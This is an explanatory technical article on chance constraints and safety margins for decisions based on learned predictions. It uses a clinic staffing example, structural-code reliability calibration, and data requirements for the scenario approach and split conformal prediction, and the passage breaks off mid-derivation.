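# Safety margins and chance constraints for AI deployment decisions that rest on learned predictions

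## What a chance constraint is and how a margin enforces it

A chance constraint requires a decision to respect some limit with at least a stated probability. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of a factory that may have to meet demand in 90% of the scenarios it can foresee and a grid operator who may have to run the network safely across 95% of possible demand levels. In each case someone must decide before the uncertain quantity is known, and so leaves a safety margin, which is the distance between the expected value and the limit. In older applications the expected value came from long records of demand or weather. Increasingly it comes from a trained model, and software acts on it. For example, an autonomous vehicle plans its motion without knowing where the obstacles around it will go (Bao, Min and colleagues,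 2026, *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*).

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, write the constraint as

P( F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

Here x is the decision, ξ is whatever is uncertain, and F measures how far the decision exceeds the limit, so the limit holds when F is zero or less. The small number α (alpha) is the violation probability, the allowed probability of exceeding the limit, and 1 − α is the reliability level.

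A chance constraint falls between two simpler kinds of limit. A worst-case limit must hold for every possible value of ξ, which Nemirovski and Shapiro note can be impractical or even impossible. A limit on the average must hold only for the expected value of ξ. If errors fall evenly on both sides of that value, a decision that just meets this limit will break the true limit about half the time.

Chance constraints date from the 1950s, when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were planning the manufacture and storage of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled, in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), that the "clairvoyant malevolence" of such an opponent did not suit the weather, and that the company had in any case failed to meet demand on several occasions.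 They wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), and Miller and Wagner extended it to several limits that must hold together in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). András Prékopa showed that for a wide family of distributions, including the normal, the permitted decisions form a convex set (one without dents or gaps), which makes the best one easier to find.

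### A clinic that must staff human review

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to sort incoming cases. The tool settles the routine ones and refers the rest to staff, who must review them the same day. The clinic sets its staffing the evening before, so it relies on a second model to forecast the number of referrals. The forecast is 1,000 cases a day. The forecast error (actual number minus forecast) is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. The limit is the clinic's review capacity, counted in places, with one place per case.

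With 1,000 + m places, the limit holds on every day when the error is m or less. The chance constraint therefore turns into an ordinary inequality,

m ≥ z × 50

where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − α. For a reliability level of 99%, z is 2.326 and the clinic needs about 116 extra places. For 99.9%, z is 3.090 and it needs about 155. Nothing random remains in the inequality, and Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, named this kind of rewriting accordingly. Most margins have the same build, a multiplier times a measure of spread. Structural engineers state reliability on a scale called the reliability index, or beta, on which a higher value means a rarer failure; for the clinic, beta and z are the same number.

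Much of this depends on the normal curve. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, report a result of El Ghaoui and colleagues that replaces z with √((1 − α)/α). That multiplier is large enough for every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. The table compares the two margins for the clinic.

| Reliability level | Days short per year | Extra places, normal error | Extra places, any error with standard deviation 50 |
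|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 | 64 | 150 |
| 95% | 18 | 82 | 218 |
| 99% | 3.7 | 116 | 497 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 155 | 1,580 |

(The days short are calculated for a normal error with exactly the margin shown.) Under the normal curve, going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 39 places to the margin, because large errors become rare very quickly. A clinic that knew the standard deviation but not the shape would have to more than triple its margin for the same step, and at 99.9% the margin would exceed the forecast itself. The margin needed for high reliability is therefore small mostly because of the assumed shape, and that assumption matters most in the part of the distribution where the clinic has the fewest observations. The choice of row is a separate question that depends on how much worse a short day is than idle reviewers. Structural engineers have the longest experience with that question, through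 their design codes.

### Reliability, confidence and the size of the margin

The reliability level is the target of having enough places on 99% of days. The margin, 116 places, is used to meet that target. The confidence level, written 1 − δ (delta), is separate from both and concerns the data behind the margin.

Suppose the clinic does not know that the standard deviation is 50 and estimates it from a month of past errors. The month happened to be calm, so the estimate is 40. The clinic provides 2.326 × 40 ≈ 93 extra places and believes it has 99% reliability. Because the true standard deviation is 50, its reliability is about 96.9%, and it runs short roughly one day in 32. Another month might have given an estimate of 60 and a needlessly large margin. The confidence level is the probability, over all the records the clinic might have drawn, that the resulting margin achieves at least 99%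 reliability. Records that understate the spread are about as common as records that overstate it, so a clinic that uses its estimate without adjustment has a confidence level of only about 50%, however high its reliability level. It can raise the confidence level by collecting more data or by adding a further allowance to the margin.

The required reliability level and the probability that an algorithm achieves it are easy to mix up in the literature. Dumouchelle and colleagues call the reliability level a "confidence level" and write it α, with values of 0.90 and above. They use a separate 1 − δ for the probability that their certified algorithm returns a solution meeting that level. Nemirovski and Shapiro use α for the small allowed probability of violation, so an α of 0.95 in the first paper and an α of 0.05 in the second can describe the same requirement.

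The distinction also helps with the two kinds of deployment decision. A system makes some decisions case by case while in use, such as how many places to open tomorrow or whether a vehicle should change lane now. Other decisions concern the whole system, such as whether to release, keep or withdraw it. The clinic makes 365 similar staffing decisions a year, so it can check its reliability level by counting the days on which it ran short. It decides perhaps once a year whether to keep using the forecasting model, and a mistake in that decision has effects every day until someone corrects it.

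When a decision is about the whole system, the limit is usually a rate. The clinic might keep the model only if it is 95% confident, based on the record so far, that short days make up less than 1% of all days. The 99% is now part of the limit, and the 95% is the confidence that the limit is met. "The system is 99% safe" could refer to either the rate or the confidence, and the two require different evidence.

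### Several limits at once

Clinics rarely have only one limit. Suppose this one has ten departments whose reviewers cannot cover for each other. Each department has its own forecast, whose error has a standard deviation of 50, and keeps a margin of 116 places. Each department then satisfies an individual chance constraint at 99%. A joint chance constraint would require that, with a stated probability, all ten departments have enough places on the same day.

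By the union bound (also called Bonferroni's or Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one limit breaks is at most the sum of the separate violation probabilities, here 10 × 1% = 10%. Ten limits that each hold with 99% probability are therefore guaranteed to hold jointly with a probability of only at least 90%, and some department may run short on as many as 36 days a year. If the ten errors are independent, the joint probability is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, so the bound is nearly exact. If the errors always rise and fall together, the joint probability is 99%.

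The bound can also be used to set margins, by dividing the allowed violation probability among the limits. For 99% jointly, an equal split gives each department 0.1%, and its margin grows from 116 to 155 places. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe the equal split as common but conservative. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), some conservatism can remain even when the limits are independent and the split is the best possible. For the clinic, that amounts to less than one place per department. The excess can be much larger when the errors are dependent. If a wave of influenza drives up referrals everywhere at once, and the errors move in perfect step, 116 places per department would already give 99% jointly, and the equal split wastes about 390 places across the ten departments.

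*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes an exact alternative, which replaces the joint constraint with an equivalent single constraint on whichever limit is closest to breaking. The clinic would record the largest of the ten errors each day and set one common margin that covers it on 99% of days. These daily maximums already reflect any dependence between departments. However, the clinic needs days on which all ten departments kept records, and in larger problems taking the maximum can make the optimisation much harder to solve.

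### How badly the limit breaks

A chance constraint does not limit the size of a violation. A clinic that turns cases away on one day in a hundred has 99% reliability whether it turns away three that day or five hundred.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the usual measure that takes severity into account. Value-at-risk at level 1 − α is the amount that a loss stays within with probability 1 − α; for the clinic's forecast error at 99%, it is 116 cases. CVaR is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes, here the worst 1% of days. Nemirovski and Shapiro give it for a loss Z as

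CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds τ, of τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / α

The minimum occurs when the threshold equals the value-at-risk, and the second term then adds the average overshoot on the bad days. For the clinic's normal error, the total is 133 cases, so a clinic with 116 extra places turns away an average of 17 cases on its worst 1% of days.

If the worst half of those bad days, one day in 200, each brought 600 cases above the forecast, perhaps because a neighbouring clinic had closed, and nothing else changed, the margin for 99% reliability would still be 116, since the same days as before would exceed it. CVaR would rise from 133 to about 361. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) refer to this kind of difference in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* when they write that CVaR can "quantify dangers beyond VaR".

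CVaR can also serve as the constraint itself. Since it is never smaller than value-at-risk, a margin that covers CVaR also satisfies the chance constraint. In the normal case that margin is 133 places, which gives a reliability of about 99.6%. Limiting average severity therefore takes 17 more places than the chance constraint alone. CVaR is also harder to estimate, because it averages over the worst 1% of days, and the clinic has seen few of them. Whether the record includes a single closure next door can change the estimate by hundreds of places.

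### When the uncertain quantity is a learned prediction

So far the clinic has known the distribution of its error, except in the month when it had to estimate the spread. A learned prediction is the output of a model fitted to data, used in place of a quantity unknown at the time of the decision. Its error distribution is never known. If a planner puts the prediction into the constraint as though it were the true value, some decisions that appear to be permitted may break the true limit. Bao and colleagues point this out, as do Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*. The planner therefore needs a margin, and must learn from data how large to make it.

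Developers should set the margin using calibration data, which are labelled cases kept out of training and used only for this purpose. A model fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so errors measured on the training cases would give too small a margin. The clinic could fit a normal curve to the calibration errors and multiply its standard deviation by z, as before. Or it could rank the errors and set the margin at roughly the value that 99% of them stay below, which is the idea of conformal prediction. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

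The result of a conformal method is usually stated as coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies within the margin around the prediction. Coverage can be more than a safety limit requires. A symmetric band that covers the number of referrals on 99% of days extends 129 cases either side of the forecast, because it also has to include unusually quiet days, which do no harm. The clinic needs a margin of only 116 cases. Bao and colleagues point out that, in general, coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and they calibrate directly on the safety of the decisions to avoid the unneeded margin.

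The problem is harder when an optimiser uses the predictions to choose among many options. If the clinic can send its cases to any of several review centres and picks the one with the lowest forecast load, it will tend to pick a centre whose load the model has underestimated. Errors that are small on average can be large at the chosen option. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) warns that optimisation can systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. The relevant measure is then the selected risk, the probability that the decision an optimiser returns breaks the true limit. It can be well above the violation probability measured over ordinary cases. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a related problem from before learned constraints became common, in which decisions optimised against a small sample of scenarios often break the limit under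 the true distribution. They liken this to overfitting in machine learning.

Finally, an error distribution applies only to one model on one population. The clinic's 50 describes this forecasting model, with the patients the clinic served and the version of the AI tool it ran while it collected the calibration data. The errors change if the clinic retrains the forecaster or takes over a neighbour's patients, or if the supplier updates the tool so that it refers more borderline cases. Each of these changes can produce a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set the margin and the data met in use. The inequality m ≥ z × 50 does not reveal the shift, so a clinic that does not recheck its forecast errors will learn of it by running out of places.

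## Calibration studies: how structural codes choose a failure probability

Structural engineers choose a reliability level for every building and bridge in a country through design codes, the rules that designers must follow, whereas the clinic chooses one only for itself. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that the codes contained no formal reliability targets before 1970. Researchers proposed targets during the 1970s, and code committees adopted them from about 1985. A committee now picks a tolerated failure probability and adjusts the margins in the code until typical designs come close to it. Engineers call this adjustment calibration, a different sense of the word from the calibration data of conformal prediction.

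### From a failure probability to a partial safety factor

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) publishes reference models for reliability calculations. The JCSS's *Reliability* defines the reliability index for a failure probability P as

β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below x. A beta of 3.1 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. A beta of 4.2 corresponds to about 1 in 75,000, which the committee rounds to 1 in 100,000. The 99% rule for electricity reserves, by comparison, amounts to a beta of 2.3.

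In the clinic only the demand was uncertain. A structure has an uncertain resistance R as well as an uncertain load E, and it fails when R − E is negative. If both follow normal curves and are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is the mean resistance minus the mean load, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Beta is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero:

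β = (mean resistance − mean load) / √(variance of resistance + variance of load)

For the clinic, whose capacity had no variance, this is simply the multiplier z.

Take a steel rod that holds up a platform. The largest load in a year has a mean of 100 kilonewtons (kN) and a standard deviation of 20. The strength of such rods has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. Engineers call this ratio the coefficient of variation. Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, gives typical values of 5% for the strength of steel, 15% for concrete and 20–40% for variable loads. To reach a beta of 4.2, the mean strength μ must satisfy

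μ − 100 = 4.2 × √((0.1μ)² + 20²)

which gives μ ≈ 227 kN, more than twice the average yearly maximum.

Designers do not solve such an equation for every rod. They start from characteristic values, usually a strength that 95% of specimens exceed and a load that stays unexceeded in 98% of years. For the rod these are 190 and 141 kN. They then divide the strength by one partial safety factor and multiply the load by another. Sørensen shows how to derive the factors from the design point, the most likely combination of strength and load at which the structure fails. In the example the design point lies at 155.5 kN, where the strength is 3.15 standard deviations below its mean and the load 2.78 above. The factors are therefore

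strength: 190 / 155.5 ≈ 1.22

load: 155.5 / 141 ≈ 1.10

The designer only has to check that 190/1.22 is at least 1.10 × 141, without calculating a probability. The two factors give a beta of 4.2 only for strengths and loads with these spreads, but a code applies the same few factors to thousands of different designs. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for load-bearing structures, the usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones such as wind, snow and people.

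### Balancing the cost of safety against the cost of failure

A stronger structure costs more to build and is less likely to fail. Vrouwenvelder reduces the choice to a short formula for the total cost:

C = C₀ + C₁X + n × C_F × P, with P = exp(−X/a)

Here X is a design parameter such as strength, C₁ is the cost of one more unit of it, C_F is the cost of a failure, P is the yearly failure probability and n is the number of years. The constant a measures how much extra X it takes to make failure rarer by a given ratio. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest failure probability:

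P = a × C₁ / (n × C_F)

Suppose each extra 1% of strength adds 0.1% to the price of a building, and an extra 10% makes failure ten times rarer, as it roughly does for the rod. Then a is about 4.3. If the building stands for 50 years and a failure costs four times the building's price, the best yearly failure probability is 4.3 × 0.001 / (50 × 4), or about 1 in 46,000, which corresponds to a beta of 4.1. If a failure cost ten times as much, the best probability would be ten times smaller.

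The cost of failure includes deaths, and JCSS's *Target Reliability* acknowledges that the optimum is more controversial when the expected loss of life matters, because someone must then set a cost per life saved. Some codes add a minimum reliability that does not depend on cost. The Dutch standard for existing structures starts from a maximum individual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, as de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) explain in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*.

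The committee's own targets come from cost-benefit analyses of simple example structures. The table lists each target as a one-year beta with its rounded failure probability.

| Relative cost of more safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
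| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

Failure would have minor consequences for structures such as silos and masts, moderate ones for offices and apartment blocks, and large ones for hospitals and main bridges. The JCSS considers the middle cell, with a target of 4.2, the most common design situation. It also advises a higher target for parts that would collapse suddenly than for parts that would give some warning.

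The Eurocodes use a central target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 for the whole period. National authorities may choose another value (Formichi 2025, *EN 1990 Eurocode*). The corresponding index for a single year is 4.7. De Vries and colleagues show that 3.8 and 4.7 match only if failure in one year is independent of failure in the next. Failures in most structures are not independent in this way, because a beam that happens to be weak is weak every year. In their calculation for a concrete bridge without deterioration or traffic growth, the yearly failure probability is highest at the start and then falls, since the bridges that survive are mostly the stronger ones. An annual target and a lifetime target can therefore require different margins. The same problem arises for a prediction model when part of its error stays constant from day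 to day.

Sørensen describes the simplest alternative to basing the target on cost, in which a committee calculates the reliability of designs made under the existing code and adopts it as the target for new ones. This method relies on experience, since the older designs have stood for decades. Only fields that already have an accepted practice with a long record can use it.

### Should the target fall when uncertainty is large?

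The JCSS advises designers to use a lower reliability class when the load or the resistance has a coefficient of variation above 40%, as in many accidental and seismic situations, because it considers the extra cost of high reliability prohibitive in such cases. If both coefficients are below 10%, it advises a higher class, because the additional safety costs little.

In the rod example, if the coefficient of variation of the yearly load rises from 20% to 40%, the mean strength needed to keep a beta of 4.2 rises from 227 kN to 313 kN. Raising beta from 3.7 to 4.2 then takes 33 kN of added strength instead of 21. That makes the extra safety about half again as expensive, and by Vrouwenvelder's formula the cheapest failure probability rises by roughly the same proportion. However, moving from "normal" to "large" cost in the middle column of the table raises the tolerated probability fifty-fold.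 The economics support the direction of the advice, but a change that large would require a much steeper rise in cost than the rod's.

Applying the advice to AI by lowering the target wherever errors are large would reward developers for leaving them large. There is still a case for doing so, because a model with widely scattered errors may need a margin so large that the system becomes useless, and a somewhat less reliable system could still be better than whatever it replaces. But this argument takes the uncertainty as given. Unlike an engineer, who cannot make earthquakes more regular, a developer can often reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data, restricting the system to cases it predicts well, or passing the difficult ones to a person.

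The committee's rule also depends on someone having measured the spread. A load that varies by 50% around a well-recorded mean is expensive to design for, but the designer knows how much protection the margin gives. When a model is given unfamiliar data, its errors may have a spread that nobody has measured, and the JCSS excludes failures due to ignorance from its table. For extreme consequences, where total costs are more than about ten times the construction cost, the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and notes that the right decision may be not to build. A developer can likewise decide not to release a system. The lower target therefore seems defensible for AI only where the spread is measured, where reducing the spread would cost more than it saves, and where the cost of failure includes the harm to people outside the company.

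### What reliability the codes deliver

Because one set of factors covers so many designs, a code can meet its target on average and still miss it in particular cases. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, tested this by designing many structural elements with the Eurocode factors and calculating the reliability of each. They varied the material, the failure mode, the type of load and the ratio between self-weight and other loads. To make reliability more uniform, they recommend a lower factor for self-weight in materials that vary little and slightly larger factors for wind and snow. They also recommend stating reliability targets for one year instead of fifty.

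Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) measured this unevenness in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, examining 810 design cases under each of the three rules that countries may use for combining loads. The weighted average beta over 50 years was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on the rule, against the target of 3.8. Under the rule with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so structures that all comply with the same code had failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 290,000.

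Köhler and colleagues then searched for the load factors that would bring beta closest to 3.8 across the cases. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The single factor of 1.5 for variable loads split into 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of beta fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The revised Eurocodes nevertheless keep 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi, who chairs the responsible committee, quotes three reasons for caution from a background report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC): doubts about the theoretical basis, no urgent need for change given the track record, and possibly far-reaching economic consequences.

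Other studies agree more on the scatter than on the average. The JRC calculated betas from 2.9 to 6.8 for members designed with different countries' national choices. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also reports a large scatter, with a non-negligible share of designs falling short of the target. But it reports an average that generally exceeds the target, while Köhler and colleagues found one slightly below it. The average depends heavily on the probability models each team assumes. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge this about their own figures and regard the scatter as the more robust result.

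### A more accurate formula and a smaller margin

One calibration study deals with a formula that is close to a learned prediction. Engineers have no complete physical theory of how a concrete slab without shear reinforcement fails in shear (by cracking diagonally near a support), so the Eurocode formula for its shear strength is an empirical fit to laboratory tests. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, compared it with a formula from the Model Code 2010 of the fib, the international federation for structural concrete. They first checked both formulas against the same database of shear tests. The ratio of measured to predicted strength had a coefficient of variation of 24% for the Eurocode formula and 19% for the Model Code formula.

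They then set up 15,120 design scenarios for the Eurocode formula, with different slab depths, concrete strengths, reinforcement and loads, and weighted them by how often each ratio of loads occurs in practice. They chose the partial factor on resistance that brought the betas as close as possible to a yearly target of 4.7. The Eurocode formula needed a factor of 1.53 and the Model Code formula 1.36, so designers who use the Model Code formula, which is more accurate, can count on about 13% more strength for the same reliability. In the scenarios with traffic loads, the error of the Eurocode formula accounted for about 70% of the variance that determined beta, and variation in the concrete contributed little.

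The factor of 1.53 applies only after the Eurocode formula's predicted strength is reduced to about 85%, a step the code does not include. Without that reduction, the formula would need a factor of about 1.80, against the 1.5 in force, and Slobbe and colleagues conclude that the present margin is insufficient. The Model Code formula's lower factor of 1.36 holds only for concretes with a strength of 20 or 40 megapascals. When the scenarios included concretes up to 80 megapascals, the factor rose to 1.50, almost as large as the Eurocode formula's 1.53. A developer who calibrates a margin on a model's best cases and then applies it to all cases would make the same mistake as an engineer who used 1.36 for the stronger concretes.

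In wind design, *Probability based calibration of pressure coefficients* finds that, for a yearly beta of 4.3, the usual factor of 1.5 is adequate when engineers measure the wind pressure on a model of the building in a wind tunnel. The factor needs to be about 1.8 when they take the pressure mainly from general tables in a code. The saving from the lower factor gives designers a reason to pay for better information, unlike the advice to lower targets when uncertainty is large.

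### Nominal and observed failure probabilities

The JCSS states that its reliability targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error, ignorance and non-structural causes. A beta of 4.2 therefore does not predict that one building in 100,000 will collapse each year, and the calculated value would not change if a contractor left out half the reinforcement. Formichi notes that the basic Eurocode also makes no allowance for gross human errors. It relies on separate measures against them, such as design checks and inspections during construction.

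The figure also depends on conventions. The JCSS asks engineers to use standardised types of distribution, and the choice greatly affects such small probabilities. The calculation above used a normal distribution for the rod's load, but engineers more often describe yearly maximum loads with the Gumbel distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. With a Gumbel load of the same mean and standard deviation, the rod's yearly failure probability would be about 1 in 2,100 instead of 1 in 75,000, and its beta would be 3.3. Sørensen therefore advises engineers to treat the calculated reliability as "a measure for comparison only" when the probability models contain much subjective judgement.

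For these reasons engineers call such probabilities nominal. They are useful for comparing two designs under the same conventions, or a new design with an old one whose performance is known. Köhler and colleagues note that countries have used the three Eurocode rules for roughly 20 years without any reported rise in failures, although two of the rules give averages well below the target. This record is good evidence that the buildings are acceptably safe, but weak evidence that the true failure probability is 1 in 14,000 over 50 years, because checking that figure directly would take a very large number of structures.

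A reliability level from an AI system's calibration data is nominal in the same sense, because it leaves out software faults, misuse and staff who misread the output. AI developers also usually lack the second half of the engineers' method, a population of older systems built to the same conventions and known to have performed well.

### What keeps the domain stable

The method works for structures partly because their materials are well known and kept consistent. Taras (2021) counts around 70 years of experience with standard steel grades at essentially the same notional safety level. De Vries and colleagues mention that steel suppliers test their product on delivery, which cuts off the part of the distribution below the nominal strength. The low tail, where the rod's failures come from, is therefore thinner than a fitted curve would suggest. No comparable test removes a prediction model's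 worst errors before they reach the user.

Structures also fail in ways that engineers have catalogued, such as bending, buckling and shear, so each check in a code has a definite limit. The loads do not respond to the design. Wind, for example, does not blow harder because a designer has used a thinner column. Engineers can therefore estimate loads from past records, typically 40 to 50 years of measurements, without considering how their own decisions will change them. In contrast, an AI system's users may adapt to it, and attackers may look for inputs on which it fails.

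The weak point is that codes use those records to estimate snow and wind loads as if the climate were stationary, meaning that the frequency and size of extremes stay the same. Köhler and Sørensen (2024) note in *Codification and load combination factors* that even the evidence from past data is not very consistent, and that the codes use zones to allow for regional differences in the size of these loads but ignore regional differences in the coefficient of variation. Where snow varies more from year to year than a code assumes, the same partial factor gives a lower reliability. Climate change adds to the problem because it can alter both the average yearly maximum and its spread.

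If the mean and standard deviation of the rod's yearly maximum load both rose by 10%, beta would fall from 4.2 to 3.7 and the yearly failure probability would rise about eightfold, to 1 in 9,400. The rod would still pass its original check, because that check uses a characteristic load taken from the old records. Every other structure designed from the same snow or wind map would lose reliability at the same time.

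De Vries and colleagues address changes that engineers can foresee, such as deterioration and growing traffic. If a target covers the whole lifetime, low failure probabilities in the early years can offset an unacceptably high one at the end. They therefore propose that the target should apply to every year of the projected life, and that engineers should calculate in advance whether it will be met. This requires a forecast of those changes. Engineers can make one for bridges because traffic grows and steel corrodes over decades, which also leaves time to inspect and strengthen the structure.

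## Proofs for stable data: how many observations a reliability level needs

The failure probabilities in structural codes come from curves that engineers fit to their records and extend far beyond the largest value anyone has measured. Other methods rely less on the shape of the curve, and some use no curve at all, but they need wider margins or more data. All the methods below assume that the cases seen in use come from the same source as the cases used to set the margin. The next section covers data that change.

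### Margins from a known curve and from a known spread

If the clinic's errors really are normal with a known standard deviation, its margin of 2.33 standard deviations gives exactly 99% reliability.

The assumption also lets a short record support a high reliability level. Suppose the clinic has to estimate the standard deviation from 30 days. The chi-squared distribution gives 95% confidence that the true value is at most 1.27 times the estimate, so a margin of 2.96 estimated standard deviations gives 99% reliability at a 95% confidence level. With the same 30 days, a margin of 5.43 would give 99.999% reliability at the same confidence level. The clinic has observed nothing close to a 1-in-100,000 day, so the 5.43 figure depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

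A clinic that knows only the mean and the variance can use Cantelli's inequality. For an error e with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any margin γ above zero,

P(e ≥ γ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + γ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for γ gives the margin, a derivation that *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) sets out line by line:

γ = σ × √((1 − α)/α)

For 99% the multiplier is √99, or 9.95, which gives the clinic's 497 places. Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches it. In that distribution, the clinic receives five fewer cases than forecast on 99 days out of 100 and 497 more on the remaining day.

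Few forecasters have errors like that, and a planner who can rule them out may use a smaller multiplier. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) lists formulas for the multiplier under five assumptions about the errors. The table applies them to the clinic. Student's t is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, scaled here to the same standard deviation.

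| Assumption about the error | Multiplier at 99% | Extra places at 99% | Multiplier at 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 116 | 4.26 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.65 | 132 | 16.5 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.71 | 236 | 149 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 330 | 211 |
| Mean and variance only | 9.95 | 497 | 316 |

Assuming that the error distribution has a single peak cuts the Cantelli margin by about a third. This assumption is reasonable for some physical systems. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) argues that a moving system disturbed by single-peaked noise keeps a single-peaked distribution over short intervals, and uses a wider bound where that fails. But if a forecaster errs in one direction on quiet days and in the other on busy days, its error distribution could easily have two peaks.

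Roald and colleagues also took 2,207 hourly forecast errors from the Austrian grid, assigned them to a standard test network, and allowed each line or generator limit to be violated up to 10% of the time. With the Cantelli margin, the limits that constrained the solution were violated only 0.25% of the time on average, and generation cost more than under any other assumption. They add that at a violation probability of around 1%, such large margins might leave the operator with no workable plan. Grid researchers still calculate both a Cantelli bound and a normal probability for the same limits, as in *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (2026).

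Cantelli's inequality also requires the true variance, which is a less obvious weakness. If the clinic had the extreme distribution described above, there would be a 55% chance that a 60-day record contained no bad days. From such a record, the clinic would estimate a standard deviation of zero and provide no margin. The remaining methods avoid this problem by using the number of observations instead of an estimated spread.

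### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach in the mid-2000s. The planner collects N independent scenarios, such as recorded days, and picks the cheapest decision that respects the limit in every one of them. The decision will still break the limit in some scenarios outside the sample. Its true violation probability V depends on which scenarios the planner happened to draw. Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, if the problem is convex and has d decision variables,

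P(V > α) ≤ Σ C(N, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. If it is no larger than δ, the decision has a reliability level of 1 − α at a confidence level of 1 − δ. The distribution of the scenarios does not appear in the formula.

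The number of decision variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can determine the solution. Suppose the clinic sets a separate margin for each of its ten departments and wants all ten to have enough places on the same day. The smallest sufficient margin for each department equals the largest error in its own record, so up to ten days determine the solution, and on each of those days it only just holds. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, one variable requires 299 scenarios, two require 473, ten require 1,568 and a hundred require about 11,700. The clinic would therefore need more than four years of records to set ten separate margins, compared with ten months for one common margin.

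*On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) notes that the bound stays valid if the planner replaces d with any upper limit on the number of scenarios that can determine the solution. The clinic could use d = 1 if it could prove in advance that the same influenza wave always produces the worst day in every department. Observing this pattern in the sample would not be enough.

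Requiring the margin to cover every scenario also lets one unusual day set it, such as the day a neighbouring clinic closed. The planner may discard some scenarios, but then needs a larger sample. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the bound for a procedure that repeatedly removes the scenarios that determine the current solution. With r discards the sum runs to r + d − 1, so a clinic with one margin needs 473 days of data to discard its worst day. Other ways of choosing the discards can make the bound looser. The planner must also fix r before seeing the data, and O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise an earlier study for choosing it afterwards.

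### Split conformal prediction

Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed split conformal prediction in 2002, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025). The proof that its ranked errors give a valid margin has five steps.

1. The developer trains the model on one part of the data and keeps n cases for calibration. Each calibration case receives a score, which for the clinic is the actual number of referrals minus the forecast.
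2. The calibration cases played no part in training, so the model treats them as it will treat the next case. If those n cases and the next one are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too, a step that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states as a lemma.
3. Arrange the n + 1 scores in order. If there are no ties, the next case is equally likely to take any position, so each position has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
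4. Set the margin at the k-th smallest calibration score. The next score exceeds it only by taking one of the top n + 1 − k positions, which has a probability of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).
5. To keep this probability at α or below, choose k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the result holds for small samples and for any model, even one that fits the data very badly; a bad fit only makes the margin wide.

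The rule also yields the minimum amount of data. There are only n calibration scores, so k cannot exceed n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

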